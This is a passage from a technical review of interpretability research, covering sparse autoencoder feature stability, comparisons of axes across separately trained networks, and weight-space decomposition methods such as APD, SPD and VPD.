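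Rotation within the plane also can't fully explain the low reappearance probability. In two dimensions, about a quarter of all directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 with any given direction, so accidental matches are common. Four evenly spaced directions from another run would match every direction in the plane, and twenty random ones would match any given direction more than 99% of the time. We would expect a reappearance probability of 0.25 if the other run had only one random direction in the plane. Many of the learned directions must therefore bunch together or point partly out of the plane. In GPT-2, by contrast, the unstable features span hundreds of dimensions, so a rotation could easily remove every match.

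### How much stability comes from the method

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. One type, JumpReLU, sets a feature's coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
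| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With just over 60 active features, the L1 version has almost no unstable features but explains about six percentage points less of the variance than TopK. Its stability may be partly due to leaving out the difficult part of the activations, but that can't be the only reason, since the L1 version with 91 active features explains nearly as much variance as TopK with 32 and still has far fewer unstable features. JumpReLU with 93 active features and TopK with 80 explain the same amount of variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable features.

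The activations are the same in every row, so these differences come from the method. So neither the 9.8% figure nor the 0.3% figure measures how much of GPT-2's layer lacks definite axes. The L1 penalty favors some dictionaries over others that reconstruct equally well, and it does so in every run, whether or not GPT-2 uses the favored directions.

An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee stability either. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained L1 SAEs on small networks that solve differential equations. Matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of them exceeded 0.7. Each SAE had 512 directions for a layer of 128 neurons. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would have a cosine similarity of about 0.27, so the runs agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. One likely reason is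 that 77 to 141 features were active at a time. With about as many active directions as dimensions, many different combinations can rebuild the same activation.

### Training for stability

Some researchers now try to improve stability through training. *Aligned Training* constrains the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. The reading and writing directions of an axis always meet this condition, but standard SAE training doesn't enforce it. Brzozowski and Chung found that the product was close to zero for many features. On Gemma-2-2B, the constraint made dictionaries from different seeds more similar and improved reconstruction.

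The constraint alone can't favour any decoder direction, because every decoder direction has some encoder direction that satisfies the constraint. The improvement must therefore come from the training process. This suggests that some of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs is a training failure and is not evidence about the network.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* instead gives the features an order. Gerasimov and colleagues require successively longer stretches from the start of the list to each reconstruct the activation, and they report that this makes the runs more consistent. The lack of an order was not a problem for interpretation, so the requirement matters for interpretation only if it also picks better directions. If it favours directions that explain the most variance, the runs could agree for a reason unrelated to how the network computes.

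Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had many fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained almost the same share of the variance. During training, however, some of the selected features moved towards less reproducible directions, so those directions apparently help with reconstruction and aren't pure noise.

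In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and applied the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The penalty raised the shared fraction from under 2% to about 35% among features that remained usable after training.

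Most of that increase comes from a smaller denominator, because the penalty caused about 90% of the features to collapse. With 40 active features per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained usable. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 (less than 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The penalty therefore did more than delete unmatched features, but the number of shared features grew far less than the percentage did.

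Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding single features to the residual stream while the model generated text. A language model judged 13.0% of the attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures include only features with a valid automatic description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If we count the other 115 as failures, the success rate with the penalty drops to 8.0%.

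The surviving features may be ones that Pythia represents strongly enough for any run to find. The penalty may also have reduced an oversized dictionary to a size at which runs agree more easily. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the smaller dictionary accounts for much of the benefit and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not train such an SAE.

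## Comparing networks trained separately

Training the network again from new random weights is a more demanding test than retraining a sparse autoencoder, because the network's activations, and any features in them, could turn out differently. Directions from two networks lie in different spaces, so researchers can't match them by cosine similarity and have to compare how they respond to the same inputs.

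### Convergent or arbitrary axes

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, distinguish two hypotheses about networks that start from different weights. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the networks learn similar axes, so a unit (one coordinate of a layer's activation vector) that detects horizontal edges in one network has a counterpart in the other. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks learn similar subspaces, but one network's axes are a random rotation of the other's.

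The most common measures of similarity can't separate these hypotheses. Suppose we run the same inputs through two networks and store the activations in matrices *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After we centre the columns and give both matrices the same overall size, the Procrustes distance is

$$\min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F,$$

where *Q* can be any rotation or reflection. If *Y* is a rotated copy of *X*, some *Q* undoes the rotation and the distance is zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares *XX*ᵀ with *YY*ᵀ, which record how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. Rotating *X* has no effect on *XX*ᵀ, for the same reason that rotating a basis has no effect on the projector *UU*ᵀ.

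A measure that can detect a rotation has to allow less freedom than *Q*. Khosla and Williams allow units to change places but not to mix. Their soft matching score is

$$s(X,Y) = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\operatorname{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight given to pairing unit *i* of the first network with unit *j* of the second. The weights are never negative. Each unit of a network with *N* units gets a total weight of 1/*N*, which it may divide among several partners. If the networks are the same size, the best solution pairs the units one to one, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs.

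For example, suppose one network has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a second network has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees. The Procrustes distance between them is zero, but every unit in one network has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in the other, so the soft matching score is 0.71 instead of 1.

Matching each unit to its nearest counterpart is simpler, but it favours wide networks. In an example from Khosla and Williams, two three-unit networks have nothing in common, and a six-unit network contains matches for both. Each small network scores 1 against the large one under nearest matching, but 0.5 under soft matching.

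### Gradually rotating one network

To test the hypotheses, Khosla and Williams trained two kinds of convolutional image classifier, ResNet20 and VGG16. They drew a random rotation *Q* and applied a growing fraction of it to one network's activations, computing the score *s*(*XQ*^α, *Y*) as α rose from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The score would fall if the two networks' axes corresponded, and would stay the same on average if the axes were already randomly related.

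It fell steadily in both early and late layers between ResNet20 networks with different seeds, between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different categories. The axes were therefore more alike than expected by chance, but far from identical.

Khosla and Williams suggest that functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero one unit at a time, may favour certain axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks, A and B, that apply ReLU to each coordinate of a layer and pass the results to the next layer through a weight matrix. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns A's pre-ReLU values into B's on every input. The networks are strongly aligned if that map sends each coordinate of A to a single coordinate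 of B, up to scale.

The theorem shows that if A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every axis in A's first layer that the task "uses" has its own matching axis in B. An axis counts as used if it takes both positive and negative values across the inputs and has a nonzero weight in the next layer.

The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU. The values in A's next layer change slope wherever a used coordinate crosses zero. A linear map can't remove or add bends, so B's next layer must bend at the same places. B's bends occur where its own coordinates cross zero, so those coordinates must match A's up to scale. For example, the earlier network outputs max(0, *z*₁) and max(0, *z*₂). A second network that applied ReLU to *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂ would bend along different lines, so no linear map could make their next layers agree.

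Yamins and Nayebi also give a lower bound of *m*/*d* on the share of axes that match. Here *d* is the number of units in A's layer, and *m* is the smallest number of axes that any network of that design can use and still reach a given loss. If a task needs at least 80 of 100 units, at least 80% of the axes match. Calculating *m* for a large network would be very hard, because it is a minimum over every network that solves the task. Real networks are also never exactly aligned, although the paper includes versions of the theorem that allow small errors.

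The residual stream has no function that acts on its coordinates one at a time, so the theorem doesn't apply to the axes of a causal subspace there. A similar argument could apply to the neurons that read from the subspace, since each one applies its nonlinearity along its own reading direction. But a feed-forward block usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so an eight-dimensional subspace could have thousands of reading directions, and knowing all of them wouldn't identify eight axes.

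### Evidence from residual streams

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the rotation test on the residual streams of language models. They used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with 12 other models, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, a second Pythia-160M with a different seed, and three versions of Mamba, which doesn't use attention. For each unit in one model, they found the most correlated unit in the other, ignoring sign, and then measured that pair's correlation on held-out sentences.

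The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. It was higher on the models' own axes for all 12 pairs, by a mean of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia models with different seeds had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

Most of the score doesn't depend on the choice of axes. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation with the highest score, and it did much better than the models' own axes in every comparison. They call the models' own axes "partially canonical". They report that Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), found that the axes of convolutional networks come much closer to the best rotation.

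Outlier coordinates could explain part of the small difference. A random rotation spreads a coordinate with very large variance across all the others, which lowers those coordinates' correlation with everything else. The score could therefore fall even if every axis except the outliers were arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation, because their activations were extremely large, but outlier coordinates also occur on ordinary tokens. Giving every coordinate the same variance before rotating would remove most of this effect.

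Training seems to produce the agreement. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds and data orders, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 before training, which isn't significantly different from zero. By the end of training it was 0.014, and most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens.

In vision transformers, the residual streams agree much better when the comparison allows a rotation. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, matched the units of two networks across all layers at once, then used one network to reconstruct the other's activations on held-out images. They repeated this with a rotation fitted for each pair of layers. The table shows the average correlation between real and reconstructed activations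 for four of their ten pairs.

| Networks | Units matched directly | Rotation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge | 0.149 | 0.788 |
| ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Giant | 0.202 | 0.580 |
| DINOv2 Small and DINOv2 Large | 0.353 | 0.778 |
| ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Large | 0.577 | 0.732 |

The correlation rose for all ten pairs. This is close to what the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts, which is that the subspaces are similar but their coordinates are mostly unrelated. Shah and Khosla did not try the rotations on language models because they required too much computation.

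### Matching directions instead of units

Two networks may share features even when their units agree poorly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) proposes that the networks can combine the same features differently in their units. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other responds equally to *n* independent features with equal variance, their correlation is 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for three features. The paper proves that the score would be 1 if a method recovered the shared features exactly from both networks.

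They tested this first on small autoencoders that compressed 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different seeds arranged the features differently, and nearly every neuron's best match, judged by its weights on the shared features, scored below 0.5. They then trained a separate SAE on each network and compared SAE features instead of neurons. The soft matching score rose substantially with 16 and 32 neurons but fell with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks shared few features.

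They repeated the comparison with pairs of ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet50, using SAE features instead of units improved the match in a late layer but worsened it in a middle layer. In a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it improved the match in both layers tested. The transformer's activations were outputs of feed-forward blocks, which are added directly to the residual stream. Units there may match poorly just because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, whether or not the networks have more features than dimensions.

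A better one-to-one match also doesn't mean the SAEs preserved everything the networks share. When Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network from the other, replacing the neurons with SAE features on both sides made the predictions worse in every case except the 32-neuron autoencoders. They suggest that the two SAEs' reconstruction errors add up. They also acknowledge that an SAE might construct new features instead of separating existing ones.

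Another approach for language models is to train one dictionary jointly on several models, as in *SharedSAE* (2026). Such a dictionary can help compare models, but its shared features are weaker evidence of convergence than matches between separately trained dictionaries, because joint training can reward a feature for describing more than one model. If a linear map relates two models' activations, the dictionary can use corresponding directions in both even when those directions are no more natural than any others.

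Training a separate dictionary on each network can make the networks look less similar than they are. Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same network can learn mostly different features, so low overlap between different networks might come entirely from the SAEs. A comparison between networks should therefore include repeated SAE training runs on each network.

### Why separately trained networks might agree

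Shared training data is one possible reason that separately trained networks learn similar directions. If two models learn from text with the same independent sources of variation, both may give each source its own direction. Changing from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is a weak test of this, since both contain ordinary photographs with similar edges, textures and colours. A better test would be to train networks on the same task while varying which variables are independent in the data.

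Nonlinear units explain agreement well in layers that apply ReLU to each coordinate, but they can't directly explain agreement in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest an indirect explanation, in which a stream coordinate that gets most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons comes to respond like those neurons. If the neurons match between models, the coordinate might too.

The optimizer could strengthen this effect. If Adam encourages both models to place features along their coordinates, and both learn the same features from the data, some coordinates will match. Adam's preference for coordinates can't explain the match by itself, because Adam doesn't use information about what any coordinate represents. Training each model with Adam in a different random rotation should then remove the agreement between coordinates, though directions found by ICA could still agree.

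A shared optimizer can't fully explain one result from De Varda and colleagues. They matched units in language models to small regions of the human brain, using scans of people reading the same sentences. A full random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both. Brains aren't trained with Adam, so at least part of this agreement probably comes from language itself. But the correlations are very small, and outlier coordinates could also affect this comparison.

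The method used to compare networks can itself produce agreement between them, just as a shared loss can produce agreement between SAE runs on one network. Applying the same method to untrained networks would again provide a control.

### A test inside a causal subspace

All these studies compare whole layers. To learn about the axes of a causally identified subspace, a researcher could do the following:

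1. Train several networks with different seeds, and use interchange interventions to find a *k*-dimensional subspace for the same variable in each. Keep only networks where the swaps work on held-out examples.
2. Choose axes in each subspace separately, for example with ICA, without using any information from the other networks.
3. Run the same inputs through two networks, A and B. On half of the inputs, fit a linear map *T* from A's subspace coordinates to B's.
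4. Use *T* to pair each of A's axes with one of B's.
5. On the other half, measure the correlation between the paired coordinates, ignoring sign. Compare it with the result for randomly rotated axes.

If the columns of *V*_A and *V*_B are the chosen axes, scaled so that every coordinate has variance 1, step 4 amounts to examining

$$W = V_B^{-1}\,T\,V_A.$$

If the axes correspond, *W* has one large entry in each row and column, and its other entries are near zero. If *T* predicts B's coordinates poorly on the second half of the inputs, the two subspaces don't match well enough to compare their axes.

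Choosing the axes before fitting *T* is essential, because an invertible *T* maps any basis of A's subspace, even a random one, to a perfectly corresponding basis of B's subspace.

The random baseline matters most in small subspaces. Suppose the two subspaces match exactly and their coordinates are uncorrelated, with equal variance. If we rotate one set of axes at random, the average correlation between an axis and its nearest counterpart is about 0.90 in two dimensions, 0.65 in eight and 0.19 in 256. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore be strong evidence of shared axes in a large subspace, but not in two dimensions, where random axes reach it on average.

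*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* gives a method that can help choose which networks to compare. It estimates whether two models solve a task the same way, without first describing how they solve it. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families, where 1 means that the test finds no difference between the models. Two Pythia models would therefore be a better choice for this task than a Pythia and a GPT-2. The method compares representations up to a linear map, so it can't test the axes itself.

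Existing studies include parts of the test. De Varda and colleagues match axes on some sentences and score them on others, but they use the coordinates of the entire stream. Longon and colleagues choose directions separately in each network, but from whole layers of image classifiers. Neither study restricts the comparison to a subspace that passed an intervention test.

If axes chosen independently in two networks matched much better than random ones, they would not be accidents of one network's starting weights. But the match wouldn't show that either network computes with each axis separately. For example, some weekdays are more common in text than others, and this alone might lead ICA to the same two axes for the ring of weekdays in every network. To find out whether the networks use those axes separately, a researcher would still have to change one coordinate at a time in each network.

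## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Activations are the results of a network's computation, so a direction can stand out in them, even in every training run, without being a unit of that computation. The weights carry out the computation, so they may be a better place to look for its units. If a later layer's weights consisted of separable parts that each read one direction of a causally identified subspace, those directions would be natural candidates for the subspace's axes.

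### Splitting a matrix

The simplest possible part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ. It turns an activation vector *h* into *u*(*v*ᵀ*h*), so it reads along *v* and writes along *u*. Any matrix *W* of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such parts,

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{r} u_c v_c^{\top} = UV^{\top},$$

where the columns of *U* are the writing directions and the columns of *V* are the reading directions. The component of *v*_c that lies inside a causal subspace determines what that part reads from the subspace.

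Unfortunately, the old freedom to change coordinates returns. For any invertible *r* × *r* matrix *R*,

$$UV^{\top} = (UR)(R^{-1}V^{\top}),$$

so the same matrix has infinitely many splits, each with its own directions. The singular value decomposition chooses a split with perpendicular reading directions and perpendicular writing directions, but it ignores both the inputs and what the network does with the output. For the identity matrix, it doesn't even give a unique answer.

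### How many parts each input needs

We can break the tie by counting how many parts affect the output on each input. Here are two ways to split the 2 × 2 identity matrix, one along the standard axes and the other along axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}
=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}
=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}.$$

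Suppose every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). In the standard split, the first part turns (1, 0) into (1, 0) and the second turns it into zero, so we can remove the second part without changing the output. In the 45-degree split, the parts turn (1, 0) into (½, ½) and (½, −½), and we have to add both to get (1, 0).

No other two-part split does as well as the standard one. A part is unnecessary for an input only when the input is perpendicular to that part's reading direction. If each input needs just one part, then each input must be perpendicular to one of the two reading directions, so those directions must be the standard axes.

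Now suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. Each reading direction is perpendicular to only two points on the circle, so almost every input needs both parts in any split. If we ignore a part whenever its contribution is shorter than 0.1, the average number of necessary parts falls to 1.87 for every pair of perpendicular axes, so allowing small errors doesn't favor one pair over another.

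Later processing can still break the tie. Suppose a ReLU follows the identity matrix, so that the outputs are max(0, *z*₁) and max(0, *z*₂). When *z*₁ is negative, the first output is zero with or without the first standard part, and the same holds for *z*₂ and the second part. Each standard part is therefore necessary on only half of the circle. With the 45-degree split, one part is enough when both coordinates are negative, but both parts are necessary for all other inputs.

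| Inputs | After the identity matrix | Parts needed, standard split | Parts needed, 45-degree split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Evenly around a circle | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Evenly around a circle | ReLU | 1 | 1.75 |
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | ReLU | 1 | 0.75 |

ICA can't find any axes in the third row because it uses only the activations, which lie on a circle. Counting necessary parts finds them because the count also depends on the ReLU. But the last row has the same weights and ReLU, and there the 45-degree split needs fewer parts, so the choice of axes still depends on the inputs.

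These counts stay the same if we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate. However, an optimizer such as Adam could still be biased toward some coordinates while searching for the split.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole networks in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one vector θ and looks for parameter components *P*₁, …, *P*_C, each with as many entries as θ, that add up to θ.

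A component can span several layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over many layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in weight space could contain the whole mechanism for storing this fact, and that removing that vector should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve the fact.

They want the components to meet three requirements:

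1. They add up to the network's weights (faithfulness).
2. As few as possible are active on each input (minimality).
3. Each one has a low total rank across the weight matrices (simplicity).

The last two come from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. Here, the description lists the components the network uses on an input *x*, and its length is

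$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x)\,\big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\big),$$

where *s*_c(*x*) is 1 if component *c* is active and 0 otherwise, and *r*_c is its total rank. It takes log₂ *C* bits to say which of the *C* components is active, and α is the extra cost for each rank.

The formula also gives a rule for when two parts should count as one. Suppose two rank-one components are active equally often, and a share *q* of the inputs that activate one also activate the other. If *C* is large, merging them into one rank-two component shortens the description when

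$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

With 1,024 components, the threshold is 0.5 if α is 5 and 0.9 if α is 45. If α is zero, everything merges into a single component, and if α is very large, every component has rank one. The researcher's choice of α can therefore affect whether a plane contains two mechanisms or one.

The two simplest identity-matrix examples don't have this problem. When the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the standard parts are never active together, so they stay separate for any positive α. When the inputs are spread around a circle and there is no ReLU, both parts are almost always active, so merging them saves log₂ *C* bits on almost every input. The best description is then the whole identity matrix as one rank-two component, with no preferred axes.

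Braun and colleagues make the same argument for any *d*-dimensional linear map that every input uses in full. A larger dictionary could describe the map's inputs and outputs with ever more specialised directions, but the map's components must sum to the original weights, so adding more components doesn't help.

They suggest defining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a network has separate features for "cat" and "car" if it processes them with separate mechanisms, and it has a "cat or car" feature only if some mechanism is dedicated to that combination.

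Training can't minimise ranks and numbers of active components directly, because both change in jumps. APD instead repeats these steps:

1. Run the network and use gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output.
2. Keep the components with the largest estimates. The researcher sets how many to keep, on average, per input.
3. Run the network again with only these components, and adjust them to bring the output closer to the original.

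Of the two other losses, one penalises the difference between θ and the sum of the components, and the other penalises a smooth substitute for the rank of the active components.

Each component takes as much memory as the original network, which limits APD to very small models. The researcher also has to guess how many mechanisms a typical input uses. The gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, which may be very different from the effect of removing a component. For example, when one token already receives nearly all of an attention head's attention, a small change hardly affects the head even if a large change would.

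### Why every combination must be removable

Step 3 tests only what happens when all the inactive components are absent. A decomposition can pass this test without describing the network's mechanisms.

Suppose seven unit vectors *x*₁, …, *x*₇, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle and pass through the identity matrix. We could give each day its own component *x*ⱼ*x*ⱼᵀ, which maps *x*ⱼ to itself. The seven components add up to 3.5 times the identity matrix. To correct the total, we add −2.5 times the identity matrix as an eighth component and call it inactive on every input.

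The eight components now add up to the original weights, and each day's component produces the right output by itself. This seems better than splitting the matrix into two parts, which requires both parts on at least five of the seven days. But the identity matrix has no separate mechanism for Monday, so we have only divided the circle into pieces, as a sparse autoencoder might.

The decomposition fails if we leave some of the inactive components in place. If Monday is (1, 0), running Monday's and Tuesday's components together gives (1.39, 0.49). Tuesday's component changes the result on Monday, so we have to count it as active.

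Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a general version of this trick in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The method is to make up, for each training input, a component that gives the right output on that input, and then add one more component to correct the sum. The result is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network.

Both teams therefore require that we can remove the inactive components in any combination, completely or partly, without changing the output. This also rules out calling two components inactive just because their effects cancel. If one raises an output by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, removing only one of them changes the output, so both count as active.

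The requirement also lets us combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose one set of components explains the output on *x*₁ and another explains the output on *x*₂. If we keep both sets, the extra components are inactive on *x*₁, so they don't change the output on *x*₁, and the same holds for *x*₂. We could then build an account of the whole network from explanations of single inputs. With the lookup table, adding the explanation of a second input could ruin the first.

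### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD estimates from gradients which components are inactive, but it doesn't train on partial removals. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) makes these removals part of training. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents *u*_c*v*_cᵀ. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, which allows for superposition. Each subcomponent is stored as two vectors, which take much less memory than a copy of the whole network.

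For each subcomponent and input, a small neural network predicts a causal importance *g*_c(*x*) between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

where *r*_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If the importance is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and at 0.95 it can shrink the subcomponent by at most 5%.

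Training minimises four losses:

1. The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
2. The change in the network's output when the masks apply to every layer.
3. The change in the output when they apply to one layer at a time.
4. The sum of the importances, each raised to a power *p*.

The last loss discourages the prediction network from setting every importance to 1, which would keep the masks from ever removing anything. An importance should then be high only if removing the subcomponent would change the output. SPD doesn't need APD's fixed number of active components or its rank penalty, since every subcomponent has rank one.

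The penalty also discourages splitting a subcomponent into copies. If we split one into two halves that point the same way, the correct output requires both, so each has an importance of 1 and the penalty doubles. Unlike APD's rank penalty, this penalty applies to importances instead of weights, so it doesn't push the weights towards zero.

When an input needs several subcomponents of a matrix together, the choice of *R* is still free. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this for a rank-50 output matrix in one of their toy models, saying that its 50 subcomponents "need not align with any particular basis". They treat all 50 as one component, so SPD can identify the matrix as a unit but doesn't provide meaningful axes inside it.

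Around the same time, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed a different approach, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D). According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), L3D also looks for sparsely active directions in weight space, but trains them to reconstruct gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights themselves.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the rank-one subcomponents but changes most of the rest of the method.

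**The remainder.** VPD defines a remainder for each weight matrix,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up exactly to the original. The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. To prevent this, VPD always gives it a causal importance of 0, which means that removing it should have no effect. A separate loss keeps its weights small.

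SPD predicts each subcomponent's causal importance from only the activation along that subcomponent's own reading direction. VPD uses one transformer that receives the inputs to all the weight matrices at every token position and predicts all the importances together. Its predictions can therefore reflect whether a later layer cancels a subcomponent's effect or does not use it. Based on its listed dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model that VPD decomposes.

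If VPD were trained to reproduce the output using only the subcomponents with high importance, such a large predictor could easily encode the answer in its choice of subcomponents, as in the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues report that near-perfect scores on this test are easy to get by training for it and show little about the network. They therefore leave the test out of training and use masks that may keep any of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

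Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination, so VPD adds a second set of masks chosen by an adversary. The adversary repeatedly adjusts the numbers *r*_c to increase the difference between the masked network's output and the original output, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce it. VPD also keeps the random masks, partly because they help early in training.

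Giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, many inactive mechanisms may each add a little noise to the output. If 10,000 of them each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random, the total is typically around 0.1 in magnitude. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions can raise it to about 5, even though the network uses none of the mechanisms.

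VPD makes such accidents harder to exploit by carrying the adversary's settings over from one batch of training text to the next and changing them only slightly each time. In evaluation, the adversary has to use the same settings for every sequence in a batch. Both restrictions favour masks that reveal a systematic error over masks tailored to one input.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs. They suggest asking whether the decomposition can withstand the removals a researcher is likely to make when studying or editing the model.

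**The importance and frequency penalties.** A rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one thing. For example, the matrix *W* = [1 1] adds a "cat" coordinate to a "car" coordinate. It already has rank one and reads the direction (1, 1), but we can also split it into [1 0] and [0 1], which read the two coordinates separately. If cats and cars never appear together, each input needs one subcomponent either way, so the importance penalty is the same for both decompositions.

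VPD therefore makes frequently used subcomponents more expensive. If importances are either 0 or 1 and a subcomponent is important on *s* tokens in a batch, its combined penalty is proportional to

$$s + \beta\, s\log_2(1+s).$$

The team set β to 0.5. If "cat" and "car" each appear on 50 tokens and never together, the single subcomponent has a penalty of about 433 and the separate ones have a total penalty of about 384, so VPD favors separating them. If the words appear together on at least ten of those tokens, the single subcomponent has the lower penalty. Even in this one-matrix example, the reading directions depend on β and on how often the words occur together.

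Bushnaq and colleagues give a description-length argument for the logarithm. If we store a subcomponent's weights with limited precision, the rounding error affects the output every time the network uses that subcomponent. To keep the total error fixed, we need to store frequently used subcomponents more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of their frequency. However, they say they chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments.

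A mechanism may involve several ranks or matrices, so VPD can group its subcomponents into clusters after training. A group counts as active whenever any of its members is important, and VPD scores a grouping by a description length of the same form as APD's. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing from the few pairs whose merger gives the shortest description. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the grouping at which merging stopped shortening the description.

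The grouping relies on which subcomponents are important at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as an attention head that uses one word to look up another. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups, because most single subcomponents were already easy to interpret.

Clustering after training also makes the earlier tests stricter than necessary, because the masks vary each member of a group separately, even if the mechanism only makes sense as a whole and we would never remove only part of it.

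### What the criterion assumes

All three methods assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this in VPD because otherwise there would be no separable units to find. The assumption can hold for a network as a whole and still fail within one subspace. If every input that uses the subspace needs all the parts that read from it, the minimality criterion does not determine the subspace's axes, as happened with the circle.

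The methods also assume parameter linearity, Braun and colleagues' term for the idea that mechanisms add up in weight space and that removing one means setting its weights to zero. This held approximately in their toy models and is consistent with existing theories of computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues consider it an open empirical question for larger networks. The VPD paper adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

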